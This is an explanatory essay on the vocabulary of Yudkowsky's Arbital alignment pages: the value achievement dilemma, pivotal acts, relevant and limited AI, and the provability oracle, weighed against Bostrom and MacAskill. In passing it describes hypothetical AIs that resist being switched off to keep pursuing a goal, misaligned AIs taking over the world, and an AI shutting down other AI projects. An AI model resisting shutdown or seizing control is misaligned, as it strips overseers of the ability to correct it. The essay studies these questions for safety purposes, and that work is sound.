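# How Arbital's alignment pages defined pivotal acts, wins and relevant AI agents

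## Arbital, MIRI and the problem the terms were made for

Arbital was a website of reference articles that the software developer Alexei Andreev and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began to build in January 2015. Yudkowsky wrote there mostly about AI alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI such that running it has good outcomes. In a few of those pages he defined terms for judging whether an event, a plan or an AI system would change humanity's long-term prospects, including "pivotal" for events and "relevant" for AI systems. Both terms depend on the "value achievement dilemma", the question of how life from Earth can reach an acceptable share of its potential value. Yudkowsky wrote the pages while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose staff later drew on them to explain their strategy.

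### The site and its makers

Yudkowsky first proposed Arbital to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev declined after looking into earlier knowledge-mapping software and finding that nearly all of it was defunct. About six months later, he had no better startup idea and agreed. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and design, and Andreev wrote all the code.

*Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) lists five problems that the two meant to solve, roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings, and "karma", a score for each user. For the first, each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a sequence suited to what a particular reader already knew. Later in 2015, Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on what made the project different and why the world needed it.

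The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they doubted that a site on that subject alone, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would ever win general acceptance. After Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, the team made mathematics its main topic. *Arbital* (Andreev, 2015), the site's description of itself, was begun on 30 March 2015 and still shows the change. Its August 2016 revision offers intuitive explanations for "everything", with that word struck through and "math" written after it.

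Few people used the site in its first year. Andreev opened a private test version to MIRI at the end of 2015, but many months passed before anyone there besides Yudkowsky slowly began to write on it. Even at the height of the mathematics project, the site had about a dozen regular writers and, as far as Andreev could remember, between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky therefore had hardly any readers who could misunderstand his new terms or object to them. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates the page on that term to 2015, but reports hearing people discuss it only from 2020.

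*Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a reading list drawn from the site, credits Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano alongside Yudkowsky, and dates most of the writing to between about 2015 and 2017. Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words of it. The project ended in 2017. In February 2025, the team that runs the online forum LessWrong moved the public pages there with MIRI's help and announced the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025).

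### MIRI in 2015

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original mission was to create a "Friendly" AI, one that would remain good for people as it improved itself. By 2015 the institute had taken the name MIRI and its work had become more theoretical. Its researchers mainly studied mathematical questions about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals.

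The index of Arbital's *AI alignment* pages gives a fair picture of these questions. One is how an agent can reason about a future version of itself that is smarter than it is, a problem called "Vingean reflection" after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent cannot predict everything its successor will choose, because it would then already have to be as smart as the successor, so it has to approve the design without knowing those choices. Another is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its makers correct it or switch it off. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to resist. For example, an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off. MIRI also studied logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

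None of this required an advanced AI to experiment on, and in 2015 there was none. Yudkowsky's reason for starting early appears in the index under *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*. It is that some dangerous faults will not appear while an AI is still weak, so researchers have to work them out beforehand. If that is wrong, and the faults appear early enough for engineers to fix them by ordinary trial and error, much of the case for MIRI's programme fails.

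### The ideas behind the vocabulary

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and act across as wide a range of domains as humans can, so a program that only plays chess is not one. Yudkowsky more often wrote of "advanced" agents and deliberately left the meaning of "advanced" open. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists several traits that might make an AI advanced, including learning domains that its makers did not build in, understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and finding real-world strategies that nobody foresaw.

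Superintelligence is further up the scale. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a cognitive system far better than any human across all relevant domains. Its advantage might come from faster thinking, better thinking, or many minds working together. The system doesn't have to be a machine. Genetic engineering could in principle produce a biological superintelligence, and Yudkowsky took enhanced humans seriously as an alternative to AI.

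The idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, links AGI to superintelligence. A machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work also outdoes them at designing machines, so it can design a better machine, which can then design a better one still. People have argued ever since about how fast this process would run, and much of the Arbital vocabulary depends on the answer. If it takes days, the first project to build such a machine may determine the outcome for everyone, and the main question becomes what that project does with its AI. If it takes decades, with many projects advancing side by side, it is harder to see how one act by one group could decide so much.

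In Arbital's *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky defined the field as the study of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world", and added that both "advanced" and "good" were stand-ins for ideas still under debate. The term is based on the image of a rocket that somebody has to point in a direction once it exists. Yudkowsky disliked the rival name "control problem" because it suggests a rocket already heading the wrong way while its builders struggle to turn it back. He thought "AI safety" was too weak. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge, and he wanted people to think of good outcomes from AI in the same way.

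The name was fairly new. Earlier revisions of the page, which LessWrong preserves, call the field "value alignment theory", and the initials VAT still appear in the index. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had coined the term "value alignment problem" for matching an AI's preferences to human ones, which Yudkowsky treated as the field's main subproblem.

Yudkowsky thought that no good introductory article on the field existed, and sent newcomers to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Arbital pages borrow from it a way of sorting AI systems by what people ask of them. Three of Bostrom's kinds matter here:

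- An **oracle** answers questions and does nothing else.
- A **genie** carries out a command, then waits for the next one.
- A **sovereign** acts in the world on its own account, in pursuit of broad and long-lasting aims, without waiting for orders.

The sorting has nothing to do with how clever the system is. A superintelligence could be any of the three.

Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* adapts Bostrom's scheme. It keeps the term "oracle" and turns the genie into a "task-directed AGI", meant to pursue a series of limited goals that its user sets. The closest counterpart to Bostrom's sovereign is the "autonomous AGI", which neither needs nor accepts further direction. The typology also includes advanced AIs that do not improve themselves and whose component algorithms people fully understand.

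Yudkowsky rated the autonomous kind the hardest to build but the least prone to "moral hazard", by which he meant the temptation for an AI's owners to use it for themselves, for example by declaring themselves God-Emperor. An AI that needs no orders must have the right goals from the start, because nobody will direct it afterwards. A genie's goals can be narrower, but the outcome then depends heavily on the people who give it commands.

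Restricting an AI has another drawback, which Yudkowsky made the terms to address. Suppose a careful team builds an oracle so tightly confined that it can do no harm. Other teams, some of them less careful, are still building AIs, and the oracle may offer no way to stop them or make their AIs safe. The careful team would then have succeeded without making the world any safer. The index has an entry called *Safe but useless* for systems that their makers have locked down until they can do nothing interesting. Yudkowsky wanted words that would separate this kind of success from one that removes the danger, or at least changes what people have to do about it.

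### The pages and their places in the tree

An Arbital page had a title, a one-line description and a body of text, and most pages had at least one parent page. The site's writers reserved the parent relation for pages with a strong, inseparable connection and used tags for looser ties. A page could also have "lenses", other pages that presented the same content from another angle.

Two branches of the index show how this worked. *Corrigibility* has the description "I can't let you do that, Dave", which alludes to the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One of its child pages is *Shutdown problem*, on how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, a page below that, contains a single argument. *Oracle*, described as "System designed to safely answer questions", has a child page called *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, about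 an imagined machine that can report only whether a given theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to its one-line description, people might well manage to build the machine safely, but nobody can see how to save the world with it.

Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent* is a typical page. In a few hundred words, Yudkowsky defined the term, gave one example that meets the definition and two that don't, explained why the distinction was worth drawing, and ended with an open problem. He added in brackets that a better word than "relevant" might help. The pages were working notes as much as finished articles, and an early revision of *Value achievement dilemma* on LessWrong still contains his reminder to find a citation.

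Five pages carry most of the vocabulary.

| Page | What its one-line description asks or states | Parent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value achievement dilemma* | How life from Earth can achieve most of its potential value, with AI or without | *AI alignment* | about 2015–2017 |
| *Pivotal act*, formerly *Pivotal event* | Which types of AI, if they work, could drastically change the rest of the game | *Value achievement dilemma* | 2015 |
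| *Relevant powerful agent* | That the word "relevant" is for agents that send history down a wholly different path | *AI alignment* | about 2015–2017 |
| *Relevant limited AI* | Whether an AI can be limited and relevant at once | *AI alignment* | about 2015–2017 |
| *Strategic AGI typology* | Which broad types of advanced AI it might be possible or wise to create | *AI alignment* | about 2015–2017 |

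A later forum post on the term dates the *Pivotal act* page to 2015. That places it in the months when Yudkowsky was almost the only person using the site. The wider range of dates covers the period when he and others wrote most of the alignment material.

Arbital's page tree places *Value achievement dilemma* under *AI alignment*, as one topic within the field, but the page's text treats the dilemma as the parent problem and alignment as one of the problems beneath it. The text is the better guide to what Yudkowsky meant. He was asking what would secure a good long-term future by any route, and aligned AI was one candidate. *Pivotal act* sits beneath the dilemma because it concerns the events that could resolve it. The same part of the tree includes a page on the "cosmic endowment", all the matter and energy that probes from Earth could ever reach, which gives an idea of how much Yudkowsky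 thought was at stake.

### The surviving texts

Readers today can find copies of these pages on LessWrong and on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the same forum. In *arbital scrape v2*, Emma Borhanian released an older, plain copy of the whole site because the original had become too slow to use. The data in that copy include an edit that a user proposed in September 2019.

The choice of copy matters little for most of the terms, but it matters a great deal for Arbital's central page, *Pivotal act*. GreaterWrong and LessWrong both have a version that an editor rewrote in November 2021 after checking with Yudkowsky. The new text reserves "pivotal" for good events, whereas Yudkowsky first used the word for both good and bad events. A sentence from the current page is therefore poor evidence of what he wrote in 2015, unless an older source confirms it.

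A forum comment quotes the opening of the original definition, and the archive's index, in Arbital's *By Likes*, lists the page under its first title, *Pivotal event*, with Yudkowsky as author. The one-line description there is the same as today's, so the editor changed the title and the definition but kept the description, a question that covers disasters as well as rescues. Neighbouring pages also contain traces of the first version. For example, *Value achievement dilemma* still directs readers to "the page on pivotal events".

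A little text was also lost in the copying. On GreaterWrong, *Relevant powerful agent* ends mid-sentence with a call for a limited AI useful enough "to resolve the larger". An earlier revision on LessWrong has the missing words, which were a link to the value achievement dilemma.

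## What counted as a win

In Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, Yudkowsky argued that life from Earth will eventually settle into some permanent condition, and that almost everything of value depends on which one. Winning means reaching the good condition, or at least gaining a clear way to get there. The argument rests on two claims about the far future, but its conclusion goes somewhat beyond them.

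### The two end states

On this view, intelligent life from Earth has only two stable states, extinction and superintelligence. Yudkowsky traced the suggestion to Bostrom and to his own earlier writing. Extinction is stable because new intelligent life would probably not arise on Earth afterwards, especially if the old had wrecked the ecosphere. Superintelligence is stable because a superintelligent civilisation would presumably spread through the universe and remain superintelligent for as long as physics allowed. Every other state, including the present, is temporary, though a civilisation may take a long time to reach one of the stable two. Yudkowsky called these two states "attractors", a mathematical term for conditions that a changing system settles into.

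The other claim is that a sufficiently advanced agent will very probably keep its goals. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's standard example of a worthless goal. Rewriting itself to want staples would lead to fewer paperclips, which is worse by its current goal. An AI smart enough to foresee this has a reason to avoid the change. Yudkowsky allowed for agents whose goals develop over time, as long as the framework they use to revise those goals stays fixed.

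A superintelligence will therefore keep the goals it starts with, good or bad, so the future will hold either a great deal of value or almost none. In the good case, Yudkowsky expected a future that is "fun-loving", or one that follows the values its creators' civilisation would hold after thinking them through. In the bad case, a misaligned AI makes paperclips for ever. He put all such AIs into a single "equivalence class", since it hardly matters whether the universe fills with paperclips or staples. An extinct Earth is worth about as little.

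The two claims do not fully support that conclusion. Stable goals would preserve a mediocre future as reliably as a superb one, and Yudkowsky took his examples from the two ends of the scale. His wording of the target also varies. It is "most" of life's potential value in the page's one-line description, "an acceptable proportion" in the fuller statement, and "almost all" in the passage on alignment. These targets are equivalent if every future lies near one end of the scale or the other. But if some futures lie in between, one that realised a tenth of the possible value might be acceptable to many people and still miss nearly everything Yudkowsky hoped for. He used "value" as a placeholder and listed the choice of what it should stand for as a separate problem.

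The good outcome had no fixed name. *Value achievement dilemma* uses "path to victory" and the "high-value-achieving" attractor, Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses "win", and its *Relevant powerful agent* refers to solving "the larger dilemma". None of the three uses "existential win", which would be the obvious opposite of "existential catastrophe".

### The routes and the double test

Yudkowsky named several ways to miss the good state. Careless developers might build a misaligned AI that goes through an intelligence explosion. He thought malicious developers were a much less likely cause. Engineered viruses might kill so many people that the survivors die out before reaching advanced technology. Rival powers with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, might destroy all life in a war worse than any nuclear exchange.

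He also gave three events that might lead into the good state:

- Somebody builds an autonomous AGI with fully aligned values.
- Somebody builds a task AGI powerful enough to prevent the creation of unfriendly AIs.
- People with enhanced intelligence become able to solve the alignment problem and want to. They might be individuals, or groups of, say, 64 people whose brains exchange information through computer links.

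Only the autonomous AGI would bring about the good state by itself. The task AGI would remove the most pressing danger, but Yudkowsky described it as a "band-aid" because people would still have to settle what came next. Human enhancement is the only route on his list that begins without AI, but the enhanced people would still have an AI to align.

Yudkowsky said any alternative to aligned AI must pass a "double test". It must be easier or safer than the easiest "pivotal" form of the alignment problem, meaning the easiest form whose solution would change humanity's whole situation. The alternative must also change that situation and open a clear path to victory from there.

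To meet the requirement of ease or safety, a rival plan has to compare well with the least demanding AI that would be enough, perhaps a task AGI with one limited job. The difficulty of building a perfectly benevolent superintelligence is no defense of the plan, because nobody has to start with one. The requirement of a path to victory concerns what people would do after the plan succeeded. The provability oracle fails this requirement, no matter how safe it is.

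This is in effect a rough cost-benefit comparison that treats the benefit as all or nothing. A plan that would only slightly improve humanity's chances fails, however few resources it takes, because it has no path to victory of its own. The test is for replacements for alignment work, so a plan that fails it can still be worth carrying out alongside that work.

### Human enhancement under both tests

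*Pivotal act* covers three strengths of intelligence enhancement. In the text in place since 2021, a very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points and does not work reliably on people who are already very smart is not significant. A widely used gene therapy that brings anyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 is borderline. Enhancement becomes potentially pivotal when the best enhanced people are "qualitatively and significantly smarter" than the smartest unenhanced people.

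This order makes sense if the goal is to solve alignment. The 5-point treatment does least for the people most likely to do the research. The gene therapy would raise most of humanity to about the level of today's top tenth and greatly increase the number of capable researchers, but the very best would be no better than before. That may not be enough if solving alignment takes more ability than anyone has ever had.

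Strong enhancement could open a path to victory only if the enhanced people cared about alignment, as Yudkowsky's description of the route requires, and were ready in time. If they preferred to make AI more powerful, they would bring the danger closer. A programme that began with embryos would need about twenty years to produce its first researchers, and other people would be building AIs during that time.

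It is harder to judge whether enhancement is easier or safer than the easiest useful AI, and *Value achievement dilemma* does not settle the question. One argument for enhancement is that an enhanced person starts with human motives, so nobody has to specify human values from scratch. Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter. He wanted a method that would not drive the enhanced people mad or make them evil, which is a problem similar to AI alignment.

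Enhancement that depends on detailed knowledge of the brain might cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. *Pivotal act* lists among its existential catastrophes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and soon leads somebody to a misaligned AI modelled on the brain. Genetic enhancement avoids that risk but is slow. Whether it is the better choice depends on how long the world has and how hard it would be to align the simplest AI that would suffice.

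### Bostrom's rule and "existential hope"

Bostrom set a lower target. In 2003 he argued that, for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes his later rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defined existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

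If Yudkowsky was right about the end states, the two aims are nearly the same, because a civilisation that avoids every catastrophe can only end in the good state. But someone who follows Maxipok looks for dangers to remove, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to know where a plan would lead once the danger was gone.

In 2015, the year Yudkowsky wrote the page on pivotal events, two Oxford researchers coined a name for the good kind of event. Their paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), starts from a difficulty in Bostrom's definition. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. This still seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for all the same reasons. But if humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss was never permanent.

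They answered that potential "isn't binary". They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. Under this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe even if people escape, and the escape is a large gain that balances it. They called such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one. They called the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope".

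A eucatastrophe is closer to Yudkowsky's path to victory than to a final win, because it has to improve the prospects but not settle them. If a task AGI stopped every hostile AI, that might qualify immediately, whatever people then did with the extra time. The forum post that announced the report, also called *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, classed MIRI as an organisation that reduces existential risk, but added that if MIRI aimed to build a safe AI, it was also pursuing existential hope.

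In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves worked out when the two concepts mirror each other. Her model compares a very good outcome with a much worse alternative that is still far better than immediate extinction. For example, the good outcome might be worth 100, the alternative 10 and extinction 0.

| Chance of the good outcome | Expected value now | Change if it happens | Change if it fails |
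|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 | −89.1 |
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 | −0.9 |

At even odds, success is a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe, so any action that makes success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. When one outcome is almost certain, it is the expected course of events, and only the other would be a dramatic change. In Yudkowsky's version, the alternative to success is worth about 0 instead of 10, so failure destroys whatever expected value was left and remains a catastrophe even if everyone saw it coming.

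Greaves listed human enhancement, "friendly" advanced AI and the settlement of space among the possible future eucatastrophes. She left open how much people could do to make any of them more likely. Yudkowsky's double test at least addresses that question, since it compares the difficulty of each route as well as the size of its reward.

### Futures in between

Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". MacAskill and Assadi (2026) called this premise Dichotomy in *Against Maxipok* and argued that it has little support, giving the full argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Under Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly have either very high value or almost none, and no action can produce an outcome in between. Yudkowsky's end states are divided in this way, and the current version of *Pivotal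 act* contrasts an AI that achieves "~100% of value" with one that achieves "~0%".

Their formula shows what depends on the premise:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x marks the action being considered, and b marks a baseline in which people waste the time or money instead. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving futures better. If Dichotomy is true, K can hardly change, so the second term almost vanishes and Maxipok is sound advice.

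They tested the rule on a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also lock in some authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. With K_b set at 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government would do more harm than good. Under maxipok, creating it would still be the right choice. *Pivotal act* lists a similar case, a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, as only borderline significant.

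Bostrom defended Dichotomy by arguing that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a society that passes some threshold keeps correcting itself until it is close to the best it could be. MacAskill and Assadi replied that an immortal dictator might learn what is truly good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of a change of mind. They also considered the idea that very rich people run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on moral ends. But those ends may be mistaken, and such people might, for example, build endless temples to a favoured god.

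Another defence assumes that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy, free people already come close to the best possible world, then most futures without a disaster will come close too. But bad outcomes need not have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and even a tiny chance of the worst might make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

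The last defence is that the best use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than nearly any other, so a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi were agnostic about this, but pointed out that even if it is true, different groups may divide space among themselves. Distance would make star systems easy to defend, so the first division could last. If a third of the resources went to groups that put them to the best use, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

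Yudkowsky's claim about stable goals does not help him here, because stability makes any outcome last, whether it is superb, dreadful or middling. MacAskill and Assadi used much the same idea against Dichotomy, arguing that an AGI with backup copies of itself could enforce a constitution indefinitely.

Another reason he expected extremes is that a powerful AI pursues a slightly wrong goal to its limit. The index in Arbital's *By Likes* describes one version of this, "edge instantiation", in which an AI asked to make people happy fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. If slightly wrong goals lead to outcomes like this, few AIs will produce a future of middling value. How good such a universe would be depends on what the placeholder "value" stands for, because a strict hedonist might think it close to ideal.

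The reasoning works best for a single AI that acts on its own goals and controls everything. It works less well when several powers share the universe, or when one group of people directs an obedient task AGI, even though such an AGI is one of Yudkowsky's own routes to the good state. The quality of the future then depends on what those people want, and people's goals vary widely in how good they are.

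Without Dichotomy, "win" no longer refers to one definite outcome, and "an acceptable proportion" and "almost all" become different targets. It also becomes harder to justify ignoring events that don't change the odds of catastrophe. *Pivotal act* doesn't count an event as pivotal if it raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, though it calls such an event highly desirable. If only two outcomes are possible, that event increases expected value by 2%. MacAskill and Assadi would prioritize any decision that changes the value of the future by 0.1%.

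Other parts of the vocabulary do not need the premise. Even if futures vary by degrees, an event can make a large difference a billion years later if its effects last. MacAskill and Assadi thought a lasting lock-in this century was at least as likely as extinction. The demand for a path to victory does not need the premise either, if victory means a safe position instead of a near-perfect future. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, later used "theories of victory" in this way. The goal in its usage is a state in which existential risk from AI stays negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

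The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is to give up Dichotomy and argue from the size of the danger. The second term of the formula contains Pₓ, so improving the surviving futures is worth less when survival is less likely. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 20%. Raising it to 30% increases expected value by 50%, as much as making the surviving futures 50% better would. If the chance is already 90%, removing the remaining risk increases expected value by only about 11%, as much as making the surviving futures about 11% better would.

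The world government would be worth the 5% loss it causes if it removed a 10% risk of extinction instead of a 1% risk. Someone who thinks disaster is likely can therefore put prevention first and still accept that futures can be better or worse by degrees. The loss still matters, however, so a government that removed only a 4% risk would be a mistake.

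## Which AI systems counted as relevant

Yudkowsky judged AI systems as he judged plans, by whether they would change humanity's whole situation. In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agent*, he called an AI "relevant" if it was cognitively powerful enough to be a "game-changer" in the value achievement dilemma. An AI too weak to make much difference was not relevant. Neither was a very capable AI if the problems it could solve, or the tasks its makers authorised it to perform, would leave the overall situation much the same.

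### Power and authority

His example of a relevant AI can work out which chain of amino acids folds into a given protein shape. It uses this skill to build nanotechnology and then shuts down other AI projects, in a way that its programmers can reasonably know is safe enough to authorise. If they could not know that, a careful team would never let the AI use these abilities.

By contrast, an AI restricted to proving or disproving the Riemann Hypothesis is not relevant. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and Yudkowsky saw no way that settling it would affect the danger from AI. Even a superintelligence would be irrelevant if it kept to this task.

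An AI can count as relevant by solving the dilemma alone or by being part of a larger plan to solve it, provided that no step in the plan amounts to "Then a miracle occurs".

The definition fits harmful AIs less well. Yudkowsky measured an aligned AI's relevance by the benefit people could get from it, but he added that an AI is relevant "at all" if its existence can bring about good or bad outcomes. A hostile superintelligence therefore counts, even though nobody authorised it to do anything. The condition about authority only makes sense for an AI that respects its limits. Yudkowsky was also right to doubt the word "relevant", because almost any AI has some connection to humanity's future and is relevant in the everyday sense.

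He defined "advanced agent" by nearly the same threshold. In the current text of Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an advanced agent has "enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, positive or negative". The original text used the term "a pivotal event", which then meant the same thing. The definition covers what an AI could do, regardless of what its makers allow.

| AI system | Advanced? | Relevant? |
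|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence that may only work on the Riemann Hypothesis | Yes | No, while it keeps to the task |
| A program that can prove theorems and has no other abilities | No | No |
| An AI that can stop all hostile AI projects and is safe to authorise | Yes | Yes |
| A misaligned AI that can take over the world | Yes | Yes, for harm |

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes advanced AIs more loosely, as AIs that are powerful enough to need special safety methods and that can be decisive "in the big-picture scale of events". One reader asked in a comment whether an AI had to meet both conditions, since either seemed enough and some AIs would probably meet only one.

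The page's examples support the reader. An AI that knows it runs on a computer with an off-switch, and can plan across many subjects, might resist being switched off. It would need special safety methods, but it might still be far too weak to change history. In January 2017, Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave a definition based on safety alone. It covers any AI smart enough that people need to start applying alignment theory to it, and how smart that is depends on the problem under discussion.

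Yudkowsky preferred to define these terms by effects to avoid arguments about what intelligence is. If a program was building a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, he did not care whether a philosopher would call it intelligent. Nobody can test for such effects in advance, though, so people can only argue about whether an AI could change the course of history, whereas they can measure how well it plays chess. The list of traits in *Advanced agent properties*, which also includes programming and the engineering knowledge needed for nanotechnology, only partly solves this problem.

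### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Yudkowsky saw proposals for safe AI fail in two ways. Many restricted the AI so severely that it couldn't do anything that might resolve the dilemma. Others gave the AI a task large enough to matter and ran into all the usual safety problems, especially if the AI had to act in the real world, which tends to require trusting it fully.

*Pivotal act* gives two reasons for this. Most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities, and most interesting goals can involve very complicated questions about what people value. It is easy to build something perfectly safe that changes nothing. Yudkowsky's examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

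He worked through the trade-off in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions and Bob looks for faults in her plan. Bob points out that even if the restriction works, it makes the AI less useful. A genie with nanotechnology could protect people from other AIs, at least for a while, but it is much harder to use an oracle's answers to make the world safer. If the oracle were only 0.01% safer than the genie, or 99.9% as difficult to build, that would not justify the lost usefulness. An oracle that wrote the code for a genie would be just as useful as the genie, but no easier to build safely.

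Alice replies that her oracle does much less damage if it fails. How much this matters depends on what would happen without either machine. Suppose a genie has a 30% chance of saving the world and a 70% chance of destroying it, while a harmless oracle has a 2% chance of leading to a rescue and otherwise changes nothing. If the world's chance of survival without either machine is b, it is 0.02 + 0.98b with the oracle. That exceeds the genie's 0.30 only if b is more than about 29%. Bob thinks people are in immediate danger from other AIs, so a harmless failure is worth little to him. Someone who expects the world to survive without either machine should value a harmless failure much more, and may not want to build the genie at all.

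The best solution would be an AI that is both limited and relevant. In Arbital's *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky presented this as an open problem. He asked for a task that would make great progress on the dilemma, and that a limited AI could carry out in one of three ways:

- The desired result is exceptionally easy to define in a formal goal, which leaves less room for the AI to pursue a slightly wrong one. This also requires a trustworthy way to keep its side effects small.
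- The AI uses algorithms that people already understand and does not improve itself, so nobody has to worry about whether its goals will survive its own modifications. This requires a trustworthy design for such an AI.
- The AI has so few options that people can foresee every kind of thing it might do, yet one of the options solves a problem that people could not solve without it.

The first two depend on other unsolved problems, so a good task would not be enough by itself. Yudkowsky planned a section on further difficulties, but left only a note to cover what goes wrong when somebody eagerly says "We just need AI that does X!"

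Arbital's *List*, an outline of topics in the field, includes a remark that newcomers are bad at inventing such tasks because they don't understand which tasks are cognitively limited. The example is "tool AI", Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for an AI that would calculate and recommend actions but leave people to carry them out. To give good advice on any subject, an AI needs to understand the world about as well as one that acts in it, even though only giving advice sounds limited.

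Yudkowsky proposed the task AGI as a limited AI that could still be relevant. His clearest example of a limited AI that is irrelevant, as far as anyone knows, is the provability oracle.

### The provability oracle

To use the oracle, a person writes a theorem in a formal language and gives it to the AI. The AI looks for a proof and sends it to a verifier, a simple program that checks each step. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then discards the proof. *Relevant limited AI* describes proofs in higher-order logic, a formal language that several proof-checking programs use. The dialogue uses Zermelo-Fraenkel (ZF) set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, but the argument is the same.

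People would have to trust the verifier but not the AI. If the verifier works properly, an output of 1 means that the theorem has a proof, whatever the AI's motives. An output of 0 could mean that the theorem is false or impossible to prove, or that the AI failed to find a proof or declined to give one.

*The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's website, asks a similar question about an imaginary machine that can report whether any given program will eventually stop. It asks which program's answer would be most useful to civilisation, and whether it could help solve global warming. An ideal version of Yudkowsky's oracle would have the same power. To find out whether a theorem has a proof, one could write a program that tries every possible proof in turn and stops when one works, then ask the machine whether that program stops. Conversely, if a program stops, a record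 of its run can serve as a proof that it does. The ideal oracle could therefore answer an enormous range of questions, but it is hard to find one whose answer would save the world.

An oracle that outputs only a single bit per question can also reveal a longer answer over many questions. In a comment under the dialogue, a reader compared the oracle to a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. Even if the program doesn't print the solution, a user can find it by asking whether there is a solution that starts with 0 or with 1, then asking about the next digit, and so on. The same method could recover a discarded proof, although a long proof would take a very large number of questions, and the user would still have to know which theorem to ask about.

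Alice first suggests the Riemann Hypothesis. Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the oracle would advance mathematics in general, perhaps further than people could in two hundred years. Bob agrees that some fields would be decades ahead, but he thinks MIRI's would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month". He says its researchers almost never had an exact theorem whose provability they didn't know, except for perhaps seven days at a time, and spent most of their effort working out what the theorems should be.

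The strongest part of the argument is that alignment researchers in 2015 had no formal statement of what it would mean for an AI to be safe in the real world. The oracle could not supply that statement, and without it they had nothing to give the oracle. The estimate of a week or a month is much weaker evidence, because it describes the working habits of a few people who had never had such a machine. They might have chosen different problems if proofs had required no effort.

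Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems itself, for example about the design of other AIs. This would make the oracle more useful by removing the restriction that made it safe. Bob objects that the AI would have many more ways to influence future AI, so people would have to trust it again.

Another response is that humanity should build provability oracles and no other kind of AI. Yudkowsky answered that humanity cannot coordinate well enough to keep to such a choice indefinitely. A commenter made a similar point in reply to *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, in which the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, asked LessWrong readers for such questions. The commenter wrote that an AI that doesn't destroy the world "doesn't automatically save the world".

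According to *Pivotal act*, MIRI would make the oracle a high-priority research topic if somebody found a use for it that put humanity on a direct path to winning. That person would have to describe theorems whose truth would change the situation. Yudkowsky did not accept a plan to build the oracle first and hope that someone else would think of the theorems, which he called a "hail Mary" step.

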